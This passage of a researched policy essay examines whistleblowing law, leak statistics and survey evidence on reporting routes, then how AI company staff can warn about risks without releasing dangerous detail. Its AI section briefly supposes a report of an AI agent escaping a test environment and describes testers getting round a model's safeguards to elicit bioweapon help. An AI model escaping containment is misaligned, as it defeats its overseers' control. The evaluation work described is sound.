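Leak referrals are weak evidence that whistleblower protections reduced leaks. Referrals had fallen by more than half by 2015 under the new statute, but they reached 120 in 2017 under the same statute. Although they then fell every year after contractors gained protection, the 2020 figure was still higher than in most years before 2017.

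Politics explains the jump at least as well as channels do. A new administration took office in 2017, and its attorney general said he was tripling the number of active leak investigations, as Euronews (2019) reported. POGO found that the CIA drove the increase in referrals and that many of the referrals concerned leaks from months or years earlier, under President Obama. Leaders can choose to refer more cases at any time, including old ones. Axios' *Gabbard says she's referred intel leaks to the DOJ* (2025) reports that Gabbard announced two referrals, with a third to come, during another crackdown.

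The count is also a poor measure of harm. Intel Today's *Annual number of suspected criminal leaks undiminished by Obama's policy* (2017) relays the federation's warning that the number of referrals reflects neither the volume of material released nor the damage done. The total for 2010, when Chelsea Manning released hundreds of thousands of documents, is one of the lowest in the table. These figures would not include MacLean's disclosure, because it was not classified.

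The most serious gap is that officials rarely find out who leaked. Aftergood (2010), in *FBI Found 14 Intel Leak Suspects in Past 5 Years*, reports that agencies made 183 referrals between 2005 and 2009. The FBI opened 26 investigations, some perhaps on its own initiative, and identified 14 suspects, about one for every 13 referrals. Without a name, no one can ask whether the source had first tried an inspector general, had been too afraid to try, or had no complaint to make. A useful study would need to sort leaks by motive and by what the source had done beforehand. The U.S. Code's *Semiannual Reports on Investigations of Unauthorized Disclosures of Classified Information* already requires reports to Congress on leak investigations every six months, and those might be a place to start.

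### Leaks from the top

In *The Leaky Leviathan* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2013), the law professor David Pozen argues that many leaks come from senior officials, who leak to promote a policy, test public reaction, flatter a reporter or damage a rival. He doubts that most come from disaffected junior staff. He also explains why governments loudly condemn leaks but punish few leakers. Presidents and their aides want to put out information unofficially. If the government prosecuted every real leak, reporters and foreign governments would realise that any unpunished "leak" was an official message. Tolerating some real leaks keeps the source of planted stories ambiguous, so the stories remain believable.

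An obvious weakness in Pozen's argument is that he has to rely on what officials and journalists have said about leaking over the years, because nobody can have a reliable breakdown of leakers by rank if few are ever identified. Later events fit his argument. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists told Euronews that some leaks in Trump's first term came "right out of the oval office", which he called almost unheard of.

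If Pozen is right, better whistleblowing channels can affect only a minority of leaks. Suppose, for illustration, that 70 of every 100 leaks come from officials pursuing their own ends and 30 from people with a real complaint. A reform that stopped half of the 30 would reduce the total by only 15, and a modest rise in other leaks could hide that drop. An unchanged total therefore would not prove that the reform had failed. The 15 leaks it prevented might also have been the most harmful, since a senior official planting a story usually has little reason to hand over thousands of documents.

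### Britain trusts the authorised routes

Britain also doesn't protect intelligence officers who go public, and it restricts them mainly through criminal law. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, a current or former member of the security and intelligence services commits a crime by disclosing any information about that work without authority. Prosecutors don't have to show that the disclosure did damage, though they do for most other officials. The Act contains no public-interest defence, and the whistleblowing provisions of British employment law don't cover staff of MI5, MI6 and the signals agency GCHQ.

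David Shayler, a former MI5 officer, gave documents to the *Mail on Sunday* in 1997. He alleged misconduct, including a British plot to kill Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi. Before his trial, he argued that denying him a public interest defence breached his freedom of expression.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against Shayler in 2002, reasoning that the law did not impose total silence. He could have gone to a staff counsellor independent of the service, to the police, to the attorney general or director of public prosecutions if he suspected a crime, or to ministers and certain other officials. If none of them acted, he could have asked permission to publish, and if his former employers refused without good reason, he could have asked a court to review the refusal. He was later convicted and sentenced to six months in prison.

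The ruling depends on those routes working. Lord Bingham, who gave the leading judgment, addressed the risk that the recipients of a complaint would not act largely by saying that one would hope they would. Shayler had not raised these complaints through those routes, so his case was a poor one for challenging that hope. A former officer asking for permission also has to persuade the service he is accusing, much like the American employee waiting for directions from Gabbard, although the British officer can go to court. In the case of Bucur, the Romanian officer, the European Court of Human Rights was less trusting and did not consider his formal route to parliament effective.

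The Law Commission, an independent body that recommends legal reforms, moved away from the Shayler position in its 2020 report *Protection of Official Data*. It recommended an independent commissioner with legal powers to receive and investigate complaints from people bound by the 1989 Act. It also proposed a public-interest defence for anyone charged with an unauthorised disclosure, including journalists. Defendants would have to prove that both the disclosure and the way they made it were in the public interest.

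The second test would give the commissioner a role even in cases that reached the press. An officer would have trouble justifying going to a newspaper without first using a fast, independent channel, but much less trouble if the commissioner had ignored the officer for a year. But the report also proposed making some prosecutions simpler, by replacing the need to prove damage with a test of what the defendant knew or believed. Parliament passed a new National Security Act in 2023 without adding the defence.

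### Canada and the Tshwane Principles

Since 2001, Canada's secrecy law has included a conditional defence for people permanently bound to secrecy, mostly current and former intelligence staff, who disclose the most sensitive kinds of operational information. The defendant must have acted to reveal a crime that someone else had committed, or was about to commit, in the course of official duties. The public interest in disclosure must also outweigh the interest in secrecy. In weighing the two, a judge considers the seriousness of the crime, the harm done and whether the person released more than was reasonably necessary.

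The defendant must normally have tried two official channels before the judge will consider whether the disclosure was justified. The first is the head of the department or the deputy attorney general. If neither responds within a reasonable time, the person must go to an independent review agency and again wait a reasonable time. The only exception is a disclosure needed to prevent death or grievous bodily harm.

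Canada's defence resembles the EU's sequence of employer, regulator and public, but it is much stricter. It would not help someone who revealed dangerous conduct, such as a reckless policy, that broke no criminal law. Read literally, it also requires that officials did not *respond*, so a letter refusing to act might rule it out. It is a defence only to a criminal charge and does not protect the person's job.

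The Tshwane Principles, a non-binding set of 2013 proposals on national security information, would go further. They cover crimes, human rights violations, dangers to public health and safety, abuse of office and several other kinds of wrongdoing. A public disclosure would qualify for protection if internal channels had failed to investigate effectively or had produced no reasonable outcome in time. It could also qualify without an earlier report if there was a serious risk of retaliation or destruction of evidence, no suitable channel, or an imminent danger to life, health or the environment. In either case, the person would have to disclose only what was reasonably necessary and reasonably believe that the public interest in the disclosure outweighed the harm.

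The employee who complained about Gabbard would have been treated very differently under each of these rules. In the United States, publishing the intelligence would have been a crime on the first day and would still have been one after eight months without directions. Canada's rule might have allowed a defence, but only if the complaint revealed a crime and officials had failed to respond at both stages. Under the Tshwane Principles, eight months of obstruction could well have justified telling the public that the complaint existed and that the Director's office was holding it up. Publishing the intelligence report itself would have been far harder to justify, since Fox called it the most sensitive his office had ever received in an urgent complaint.

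## What studies show about who goes public and why

Officials seldom find out who leaked a secret, so leak counts can't show whether the source had tried an official channel first. Researchers can ask workers about this in surveys, and have found that most people who report wrongdoing tell someone inside the organisation and very few ever tell the press. It is much harder to show that good reporting channels are the reason.

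### Two Australian surveys

A. J. Brown, who recommended a public fallback to Canadian parliamentarians, led two research projects called Whistling While They Work. For the first, 7,663 officials in 118 Australian public agencies answered a questionnaire in 2006 and 2007. Brown (2008), in *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector*, counted as whistleblowers only the 12 per cent who had reported a matter of public interest when their job did not require it. This excluded people whose complaints were purely personal, such as bullying, and managers who had only reported their own subordinates.

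The whistleblowers listed everyone they had told, in order. Almost all (97 per cent) first told someone inside their agency, usually a supervisor. Only 0.7 per cent, or about six people, told a journalist, and on average the journalist came ninth on the list.

The project also surveyed a smaller group of volunteers from 15 of the agencies, who had reported wrongdoing between 2002 and 2004. Their cases were more complicated, and they had approached an average of 4.3 types of recipient, compared with 1.9 in the main survey. Of this group, 6.3 per cent had told a journalist, nine times the rate in the main survey. Estimates of how many whistleblowers go to journalists therefore depend heavily on which whistleblowers researchers survey.

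The second project covered businesses and charities as well as public bodies, and 17,778 people from 46 Australian and New Zealand organisations took part in 2017 and 2018. In *Clean as a whistle*, Brown (2019) found that 37 of the people who had reported wrongdoing, about 1 per cent, had at some point gone directly to a journalist, a media organisation or a public website.

| | First project, main survey | First project, volunteers | Second project |
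|---|---|---|---|
| People who reported | About 850 | About 140 | About 4,300 |
| Reported inside first | 97% | 80% | 98% |
| Ever reported outside | 10–12% | 30–38% | 28% |
| Ever told the media | 0.7% | 6.3% | About 1% |

(The table gives ranges where the 2008 book has slightly different figures in different chapters.)

Most reports made outside the organisation were not leaks. In the second project, about a fifth of the people who reported went to a union or professional body at some stage, and 16 per cent went to a regulator. According to Griffith University (2019), where Brown works, those who went to the media did so only after trying internal or regulatory channels. Brown is not reassured by the low numbers and thinks regulators and the public hear about too little wrongdoing.

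Both surveys probably miss some of the people most likely to have gone public. The first left out anyone who had already quit or lost their job. The second also covered previous employers, where about a quarter of those who had reported wrongdoing had done so. It therefore includes people who moved to another participating organisation, but not those who never found similar work.

The organisations in the second project were also unusual. About 70 per cent of the people who saw wrongdoing reported it, compared with around half in most studies, and Brown suspects that the participating employers already took whistleblowing seriously. If good reporting channels keep people from going public, the rate of going public could be higher elsewhere.

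A rate below 1 per cent can still mean a lot of people. Brown estimated that if the first survey was typical, about 197,000 Australian public servants had blown the whistle over two years. At 0.7 per cent, about 1,400 of them would have told a journalist. The 0.7 per cent rate is based on six people, though, so the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.3 to 1.6 per cent, or roughly 500 to 3,100 people.

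The same uncertainty makes it hard to judge the effect of new laws. Between the two surveys, several Australian governments passed whistleblowing laws, and by 2019 seven of the nine public-sector laws protected some public disclosures. The share of whistleblowers who told the media barely changed. This is weak evidence that protecting public disclosure as a fallback does not send many more people to the media, because the samples differed and the first was too small to rule out a doubling or halving of the share.

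Brown argues that letting workers go public as a fallback pushes employers to improve their internal channels, and quotes a compliance manager at Philip Morris who thought the fallback made "a compelling case" for improving them. The manager's view fits the theory that an outside threat makes internal reporting work, but it is only one person's opinion.

### A thousand calls to a British advice line

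The Australian figures describe people who reported, whether or not anything went wrong afterwards, whereas people who phone a whistleblowing charity are usually in some difficulty. *Whistleblowing: The Inside Story* (2013) analysed 1,000 calls to one such charity, Public Concern at Work, between August 2009 and December 2010. The charity and the University of Greenwich carried out and paid for the study. A charity employee coded the advisers' notes, after practising with a Greenwich researcher until the two agreed.

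Of the 1,000 callers, 868 had already raised their concern at least once. The table shows where they raised it each time, for the cases with enough information.

| Attempt | Cases | Inside | Outside | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 849 | 91% | 7% | 2% |
| Second | 477 | 73% | 23% | 4% |
| Third | 140 | 60% | 36% | 4% |
| Fourth | 21 | 48% | 48% | 5% |

The share of callers who went outside rose with each attempt, from 7 to 48 per cent, and callers most often said that nobody had acted on their concern. This suggests that being ignored leads people to go outside, but the rise overstates the effect on an ordinary worker because the rows describe different groups of people. Someone who makes a fourth attempt is unusually determined and may have been readier to go outside from the beginning.

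"Outside" covers regulators, the police, members of parliament, campaign groups and the media. Very few callers had gone to the media, four on their first attempt and two on a later one. This fits poorly with the Australian finding that journalists come last. Neither pattern is reliable with so few people, and the charity's notes usually end with the call, so anyone who later gave up on official channels and went to a newspaper would be missing. Still, the four who went to the media first are a reason to doubt that everyone who goes public has already tried an internal channel.

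Vandekerckhove and James compared the 868 advice-line cases and found that telling a regulator was safer than the other routes and more likely to stop the wrongdoing. Part of the difference may arise because people probably take their best-documented complaints to regulators. In *Whistleblowing as a protracted process*, Vandekerckhove and Phillips concluded from calls to the same line that a person's formal power seems to determine which recipients look like realistic options. A single hotline may therefore affect the choices of junior staff much more than those of executives, or the reverse.

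### Tipsters who won awards in the United States

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, pays people whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. Critics worried that employees would skip their companies' compliance departments and go straight to the regulator for the money. From 2014 the SEC published figures that seemed to contradict this. Usually around 80 per cent of the insiders who received awards had first reported internally or believed that their managers or compliance staff already knew.

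The SEC then stopped publishing the figure. Platt (2023), in *Going Dark(er)*, found that the SEC's report for the 2022 financial year omitted it, along with five other statistics, and that the SEC had not explained why. Platt suggests possible reasons ranging from staff shortages to unreliable records. If the records were unreliable, the earlier percentages may be too.

Even an accurate figure would be weak evidence of whether internal channels work, because it covers only people who ended up going outside. Suppose 1,000 employees report fraud to their employers, 8 of them later go to the SEC, and 2 others go straight there. Then 80 per cent of the SEC's tipsters reported internally first, although fewer than 1 per cent of the internal reporters went outside. If employers handled reports better and only 4 internal reporters went on to the SEC, the share would fall to 67 per cent. A critic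 could cite that fall as evidence that people were abandoning internal channels, even though the channels had improved.

Award winners are also a tiny, successful minority of tipsters. In the 2022 financial year, the SEC received 12,300 tips and made 103 awards. All of these people told a regulator, so the figure is not direct evidence about who talks to the press.

### Companies with and without reporting policies

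In a 1993 study, Barnett, Cochran and Taylor compared American companies that had a formal policy on how staff should report wrongdoing internally with companies that didn't. They approached 1,125 human resources executives and received 300 replies, 208 from companies with a policy and 92 from companies without one. According to Barnett and Cochran's *Internal Voice Mechanisms and Communication from Employees About Ethical Issues* (1994), the companies with policies had more internal disclosures and fewer external ones.

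This is close to the claim that defenders of tiered rules make, but the measurements are too weak for it to be good evidence. The study relied on what human resources executives believed. They probably had a fair idea of how many complaints came in, but they could easily have missed a confidential call to a regulator and would almost certainly have missed an anonymous one to a reporter. Executives responsible for a policy also have some reason to think it works. And "external" included regulators and the police as well as the media, so the result can't show whether fewer people went public.

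The direction of cause is also uncertain. A company that wrote a reporting policy in the early 1990s was probably better run than one that didn't, and may have had less to report.

The 1994 study covered only the 208 companies with policies and compared their reporting channels with how many concerns staff raised internally. Executives rated that number from 1 (none) to 5 (very many). Ratings were higher where staff had more channels to choose from and where they could report anonymously, through a hotline or a suggestion box. The analysis did not cover external disclosures, so it can't test whether channels keep complaints inside the company.

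These links were weak. The correlation with anonymous channels was 0.24 (1 would be perfect), and everything the researchers measured explained only about 8 per cent of the variation between companies. Barnett and Cochran accept that companies may instead have added channels because staff were already raising a lot of concerns.

Management's responsiveness to reports had no clear link with the number of internal disclosures. This may not mean that responsiveness is unimportant, because the executives were rating their own companies and gave them an average of 4 out of 5, with little variation. Staff might have ranked the companies very differently.

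### Nearly two million hotline reports

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) used records rather than executives' impressions. NAVEX, which sells hotline systems, gave them data on nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 American public companies. They could see the subject of each report and what the company did with it, but not what the person had written.

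Most reports had little to do with hidden dangers. About 55 per cent concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, 8 per cent concerned workplace safety, and less than 1 per cent concerned accounting, the subject for which American law originally required these systems.

Companies with busier hotlines had fewer lawsuits and government fines. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, a 2018 CLS Blue Sky Blog article about an earlier version of the research, compares companies one standard deviation apart in hotline use, which is roughly the gap between an average company and one with a busier hotline than five-sixths of the others. Over three years, the company with the busier hotline had 6.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4 per cent less in settlements.

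The differences in the number of lawsuits are modest, and better management could explain them. The companies that used their hotlines most were older and more profitable, while badly governed ones used them less. Stubben and Welch controlled for related characteristics, but nobody can fully control for managers' honesty.

Their work bears more directly on the route people take, but the two accounts of it differ. The 2018 article says there was no evidence that heavier hotline use was associated with more reports to regulators. NAVEX's *The Value of Whistleblowing and Hotline Reporting*, which Welch wrote for the hotline company's website, says it was associated with fewer. The summary of the published paper mentions only lawsuits and fines, so the 2018 article's weaker claim is safer to rely on.

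If encouraging internal complaints often led disappointed staff to take them elsewhere, companies with busy hotlines should have been reported to regulators more often. The researchers found no such pattern, though they did not count calls to journalists.

### Trust, retaliation and money

Studies of individual whistleblowers suggest some reasons why people report outside their organisations. In the first Australian survey, Brown found that officials who only ever reported internally trusted their managers more than did those who went outside at any stage. Those who went outside scored higher than the others on initiative and only slightly lower on loyalty, so they were not a disgruntled minority.

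Most of the officials who went outside their organization had tried to report internally first, and they answered the questionnaire afterwards. Being ignored may have destroyed their trust, so their answers may not reflect their original attitude. To test whether trust keeps people inside, a researcher would need to measure it before anyone saw wrongdoing, then wait to see who went outside.

Culture also complicates comparisons between workplaces. In some Australian agencies, fewer than 10 per cent of officials who saw serious wrongdoing did nothing about it, compared with more than half in others. The share of whistleblowers who said management had treated them badly ranged from almost none to 46 per cent. An agency with decent managers probably has good reporting procedures, little retaliation, less wrongdoing and few calls to journalists. A badly managed agency that copied its procedures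 might get none of the other benefits.

In the second project, people who reported outside their organization experienced at least a third more repercussions than those who reported only internally, according to Brown. That could be because employers punish people who go outside, because punishment drives people outside, or both. The survey can't separate these explanations. Employers could reduce outside reporting by treating internal whistleblowers better only if punishment drives people outside.

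Retaliation also discourages people from reporting again. In the first survey, 90 per cent of everyone who had reported said they were at least somewhat likely to do so again, compared with 59 per cent of those whose workplace had treated them badly. In the second project, about 2,270 people saw wrongdoing and didn't report it, around 60 for each person who went to the media. A low rate of media contact may therefore partly reflect fear.

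People who report wrongdoing seem to care most that someone will act on it. Australian officials who had reported wrongdoing said their most important reason was confidence that action would follow, ahead of confidence that they would be safe. This ranking may understate the role of fear, because it comes from people whom fear did not stop. Officials who had stayed silent cited both fear of reprisal and the expectation that nothing would happen. Still, the ranking suggests that even a perfectly safe channel will disappoint people if nobody acts on their reports. Krügel and Uhl (2023), in *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire*, give a related warning about systems that don't punish wrongdoers.

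Rewards can also change where people report. The SEC began paying for tips under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and Stubben and Welch found that accounting complaints then became a smaller share of hotline reports. Employees may have taken their accounting concerns to the SEC instead. There may also have been less fraud to report, since Platt cites several studies suggesting that the rewards deterred some kinds of fraud. Or complaints about harassment may have grown faster, in which case the share could have fallen even if the number of accounting complaints rose.

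### What happened when a court removed protection for internal reports

Economists like to study sudden legal changes because a court ruling can change people's incentives without changing their workplace culture. The US Supreme Court's February 2018 decision in *Digital Realty v. Somers* looks like a good candidate for such a study.

*Internal Whistleblowing in the US after Digital Realty Trust v Somers* (Andreadakis and Kafteranis, 2025) describes the case of Paul Somers, a vice-president at the property investment company Digital Realty. Somers told senior managers that his supervisor had removed internal financial controls and hidden millions of dollars in cost overruns on a Hong Kong development. The company dismissed him, and he sued under the Dodd-Frank Act. The US Supreme Court held that the Act did not protect him because it defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the SEC,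 which he had never contacted.

If legal protection keeps concerns inside an organisation, removing it should have led some people to report elsewhere. Sidley's *US Supreme Court Narrows Definition of Whistleblower* (2018) predicted that, after the ruling, employees' lawyers would advise them to go straight to the SEC. The SEC's report for that year said that a rise in tips might be due "in part" to the ruling, according to Crowell & Moring's *SEC Whistleblower Office Reports Record Numbers for FY2018*.

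A rise in one year proves little. A better test is to compare states where employees lost the protection at different times. In 2013 a federal appeals court covering Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi ruled that only people who reported to the SEC had Dodd-Frank protection. In 2015 the appeals court covering New York ruled the opposite way. Employees who reported only internally therefore lost the protection in 2013 in Texas but not until 2018 in New York. If the protection mattered, tips to the SEC should have risen more in New York than in Texas after the 2018 ruling, and internal reports should have fallen more.

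Several things would blur the result:

- **Other protection remained.** The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 still covers staff of public companies who report certain kinds of misconduct internally. Andreadakis and Kafteranis consider its remedies less attractive, but the ruling weakened protection for these workers and did not abolish it.
- **Many workers don't know the law.** In the first Australian survey, 54 per cent of officials didn't know whether whistleblowing legislation covered them. American finance staff with lawyers are probably better informed, but a ruling can't change the behaviour of someone who has never heard of it.
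- **An employee can do both.** Someone who emails the SEC in the morning can tell the compliance department in the afternoon. More tips to the SEC would therefore not prove that people had stopped reporting internally.
- **Other events happened at the same time.** Personnel complaints peaked as a share of hotline reports in 2017, around the time of the #MeToo movement against sexual harassment, so a fall in 2018 might have nothing to do with the Court.

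The available data don't answer the question well. Welch's hotline records end in 2017, just before the ruling. The SEC's figure on award winners who had reported internally stops a few years after the ruling, and awards often come years after the tip. The total number of tips has kept growing, reaching about 27,000 in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*. But NAVEX's *Two Individuals Distorted the SEC Office of the Whistleblower Report* shows that a raw total can mislead, since two people filing in bulk were enough to distort it.

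A more basic limit is that the ruling affected the choice between telling an employer and telling a regulator. The Dodd-Frank provision protected people who told the SEC, and telling a newspaper did not qualify anyone for that protection before 2018 or afterwards. Even a perfect study of the case would therefore show only how workers move between the first two tiers. Applying it to public disclosure requires assuming that workers decide whether to go public in the same way. That might be true of someone who only wants action and will go to whoever seems most likely to take it. It probably isn't true of someone who wants a reward, because the SEC pays and newspapers generally don't.

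### Surveys that find more interest in going outside

Some surveys are less reassuring for employers. The law firm Freshfields surveyed employees in 2023 and found that almost a quarter would go first to a regulator or another authority, and another 8 per cent to social media, double the 2020 figure. The share who would go first to social media was 13 per cent among people aged 16 to 34 and 1 per cent among those over 55. American respondents were especially willing to escalate, with 15 per cent saying they would post online if their employer mishandled their report, up from 3 per cent in 2020.

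Freshfields ran the survey and advises companies on whistleblowing procedures, so it benefits when employers worry about this. That is no reason to dismiss the numbers, since most people who pay for whistleblowing surveys have a stake in the results. NAVEX, for example, has the opposite interest because it benefits from research showing that hotlines save money.

The bigger problem is that Freshfields asked people what they would do. In an earlier Australian study, which Brown cites, Zipparo also asked a hypothetical question, and a third of public servants in New South Wales said they would prefer to report corruption outside their organisation first. When Brown later asked officials across several Australian governments what they had done, about 3 per cent had started outside. The two studies covered different kinds of wrongdoing, but a tenfold gap is too large for that alone to explain.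 Reporting colleagues to an outside agency is easy to imagine but much harder to do when one sees them every day.

If people posted online less often than they intended to by the same factor, the 8 per cent in the Freshfields survey would become less than 1 per cent, close to the Australian figures for media contact. The doubling since 2020 could still be real. People can now reach a large audience without having to interest a journalist, and the Australian data are too old to show whether younger workers have begun to do this. The age gap might also shrink as people get older and take on financial commitments such as mortgages. Only repeated surveys of what people have done could settle whether the increase is real and whether the age gap lasts.

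In line with the other evidence, Freshfields also found that people whose employer had mishandled their report would most often turn next to the authorities, not to social media. In a separate survey by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which Freshfields also describes, the most common reason for contacting the regulator was that the employer had ignored an internal complaint. Both results suggest that a regulator able to respond would hear from many of the people whose employers mishandled or ignored their reports.

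Public attitudes also matter, since someone who expects sympathy may find it easier to speak to a reporter. After a 2012 British survey, Vandekerckhove warned that people would support those who went to the media unless it became safer to speak up at work, according to the University of Greenwich. That prediction concerns public opinion and doesn't show how likely people are to go to the media themselves.

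### Why averages say little about the worst leaks

The surveys count people and don't record what they released. A table of reporting routes would count each of these as one person who told the media: Raphaël Halet, who gave a journalist 16 documents; his former colleague, who copied about 45,000 pages; and an official who mentioned a wasteful contract to a local paper.

One disclosure in a thousand might do most of the damage, such as a published recipe for a weapon. The person behind it may have quite different motives from the frustrated employees who usually contact reporters, so an average drawn almost entirely from those employees is not good evidence of how that person would respond to a better reporting channel.

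No survey is likely to include enough people who have published something that dangerous. Suppose that none of the roughly 4,300 people who reported wrongdoing in the second Australian project had done so. By a statistical rule of thumb, if something happens to none of a sample, the true rate could still be as high as 3 divided by the sample size, or about 1 in 1,400 here. To show that the rate was below 1 in 100,000, researchers would need a sample of about 300,000 whistleblowers with no dangerous disclosures.

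Surveys would also need honest answers. Someone who told a local paper about a wasteful contract might admit it on a confidential questionnaire, but someone who committed a serious crime by publishing secrets has strong reason not to, especially when the questionnaire comes through their employer.

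## How a warning can be given without the dangerous detail

The harm from a public disclosure depends heavily on the detail in it, so it matters how much a worker has to reveal before others take a warning seriously. How much is needed depends on what the worker knows.

### What AI company staff know

The table sorts the sensitive information that AI company staff may hold into five classes.

| What staff may know | Harm that publication could do | Who needs the detail in order to act | What the public needs in order to judge |
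|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights and training methods | Others could run the model without its safeguards, or build a similar one | Almost nobody outside the company, since inspectors can test a model on the company's own computers | What the model can do and how well the company guards it |
| Security weaknesses | Thieves could use them to break in | The company's security team, its suppliers, a government cyber security agency | How serious the weakness is, how long managers have known and whether they have fixed it |
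| Results of dangerous-capability tests | Prompts and answers could help someone cause serious harm | Specialists in that danger, such as government biosecurity staff | The type of danger, the strength of the evidence and whether the company released the model anyway |
| Incidents and broken safety commitments | Usually little, unless the account includes customer data or an unfixed weakness | The board, a regulator, anyone the incident harmed | What the company promised, what happened and when |
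| Opinions about risk | Very little | Usually nobody, because there is no secret detail | Who holds the opinion, why, and who disagrees |

The first class and the last two are mostly easy to warn about safely. It is hard to think of a warning that would require publishing model weights. A worker can show that a company broke a promise to test a model before release by giving the promise, the test date and the release date, none of which would help an attacker. Security weaknesses and dangerous-capability tests are harder because the best proof is often the most dangerous detail.

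A document can also belong to several classes. A report on an AI agent that escaped from a test environment will probably describe the weakness the agent used, so a worker who wants to reveal the incident should first remove that description.

AI companies already sort some of this information themselves. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, sets out member firms' early thinking on which information about biological tests to make public, which to share only with trusted expert networks, and which to keep private. The middle tier is useful because it lets specialists see findings that would be dangerous to publish. But if the company decides what stays private, that may include the result a worker most wants to report.

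### Information hazards and embarrassment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this problem in *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. *Types of information hazards*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists several types. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something dangerous, even if people could already have found it.

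A warning can still do harm after the data is removed. If a tester tells a newspaper that a model is unusually good at helping people make biological weapons, someone who wants that help will know which model to try. They would still have to get round its safeguards, so the risk is much smaller than if the tester had published the prompts that worked. The tester could reduce the risk further by warning people before the company releases the model.

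The main objection to the idea of information hazards is that companies can use it to hide embarrassing facts. Bostrom's definition covers harm to anyone, including the company, and his typology includes an "embarrassment hazard", as the Alignment Forum's page *Information Hazards* shows. An executive could say that a document would help terrorists when it would mainly show that managers had ignored their own safety policy. Outsiders couldn't check the executive's claim without seeing the document.

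Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could be useful to malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power or training. The first reason deserves more weight, because the public has no interest in seeing instructions for a weapon but may have a strong interest in information that would cost a company money.

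One way to tell whether a company is withholding a document to prevent misuse or to hide a scandal is to ask it to show the document to a competent recipient who will keep it secret. A company hiding a scandal has much more reason to refuse than one worried only about misuse. The test isn't perfect, because a company might sincerely doubt that the recipient can keep the document safe.

### How much proof a warning needs

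Suppose the tester in LawAI's example, whose company is about to release a model that can help with biological weapons, is considering three statements:

1. "The company is about to release an unsafe model."
2. "In May, our tests found that the model gave useful help with making a biological weapon once we got round its safeguards. Three managers saw the results on 3 June and approved the release a week later."
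3. The full test record, with the prompts and answers.

The first statement is safe to publish but easy to dismiss, while the third is convincing but dangerous. The second is much closer to the first in danger and to the third in usefulness, because most of the details that let someone check a story would not help an attacker. A journalist can ask other employees whether the June meeting happened, and a regulator with the right powers can demand the test record.

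Rules that protect only necessary disclosures, such as Article 21 of the EU Directive, favour the second statement. But the company may deny it, and if nobody has the power to demand the record, the tester may decide that only the full record will persuade people. A limited warning therefore works best when someone trustworthy can see the rest of the record.

Sometimes the warning can't be separated from the dangerous detail. Robert MacLean, the American air marshal, could not have told the public that overnight flights would have no marshals without also telling hijackers. An engineer who reveals that hundreds of staff can copy a company's model weights has a milder version of this problem, since the news might encourage spies to approach those staff.

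### Recipients who can protect and understand the detail

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes that developers give safety-critical information to government and to other developers. Independent experts in universities and civil society would receive key information and advise both groups. The right recipients depend on the class of information. Other developers should hear about a safety problem that their own models may share, but a company would be less willing to give its training methods to them than to anyone else.

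Recipients need to keep secrets well. METR (2026), a non-profit outside evaluator, sorts information into six confidentiality levels. Only researchers directly testing an unreleased model may know details such as its capabilities and developer, and they refer to it by a codename such as "playful-panda". New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations. METR warns them that meeting titles can appear on room-booking screens. It also warns them against saying that METR does not have access to a model, since people can work out a secret from what someone is willing to deny.

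Attackers also target such organisations. METR (2026) described two security incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up substantial charges. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes no sensitive information got out, but treated both incidents as near misses.

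Each additional recipient of a test record adds some risk. If each had a hypothetical 2 per cent chance of a serious breach in a year, and the breaches were independent, sharing the record with ten recipients would create about an 18 per cent chance of at least one serious breach that year. This is a reason to send the full record to one or two well-protected organisations and a summary to everyone else.

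*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends that agencies receiving reports about AI be able to keep the information and the worker's identity confidential, and that they have technical expertise or ready access to it. Without that expertise, an official might ignore a serious test result or ask for far more dangerous detail than a specialist would need.

American trade secret law already favours confidential disclosure. According to LawAI, since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. The immunity therefore doesn't cover a tester who reports a dangerous but lawful release. LawAI also suggests that an official reporting channel could ease companies' worries about trade secrets, especially if the law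 protected no other route. But protecting only that channel would have a serious drawback, because whistleblowers would have no protected way to go public if it failed.

Workers also need to know what they are allowed to share and with whom, as OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three researchers in October 2026 showed.

A worker who isn't sure whether a problem is serious may want advice before reporting it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that Koch runs, offers a service for this called Third Opinion. According to Ganz and Koch, insiders can use a secure platform to ask jointly selected independent experts questions anonymously, without revealing confidential information. The tester might ask how worried a company should be if a model greatly improved untrained people's plans for a dangerous laboratory procedure. The expert could answer without knowing which model or procedure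 the tester had in mind.

Good advice from an expert could prevent a false alarm or help a worker write a more convincing report. But the expert hears only the worker's side and lacks many of the facts. Few companies train the most capable models, so an unusual question might also reveal which company it came from.

### What Anthropic's redactions protected and cost

Redaction, or removing sensitive passages from a document before publishing it, is a more formal way to separate a warning from its evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a good example, although it wasn't whistleblowing, since Anthropic had invited METR in. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's research. If AI makes the next models arrive much sooner, people have less time to find and fix those models' dangers.

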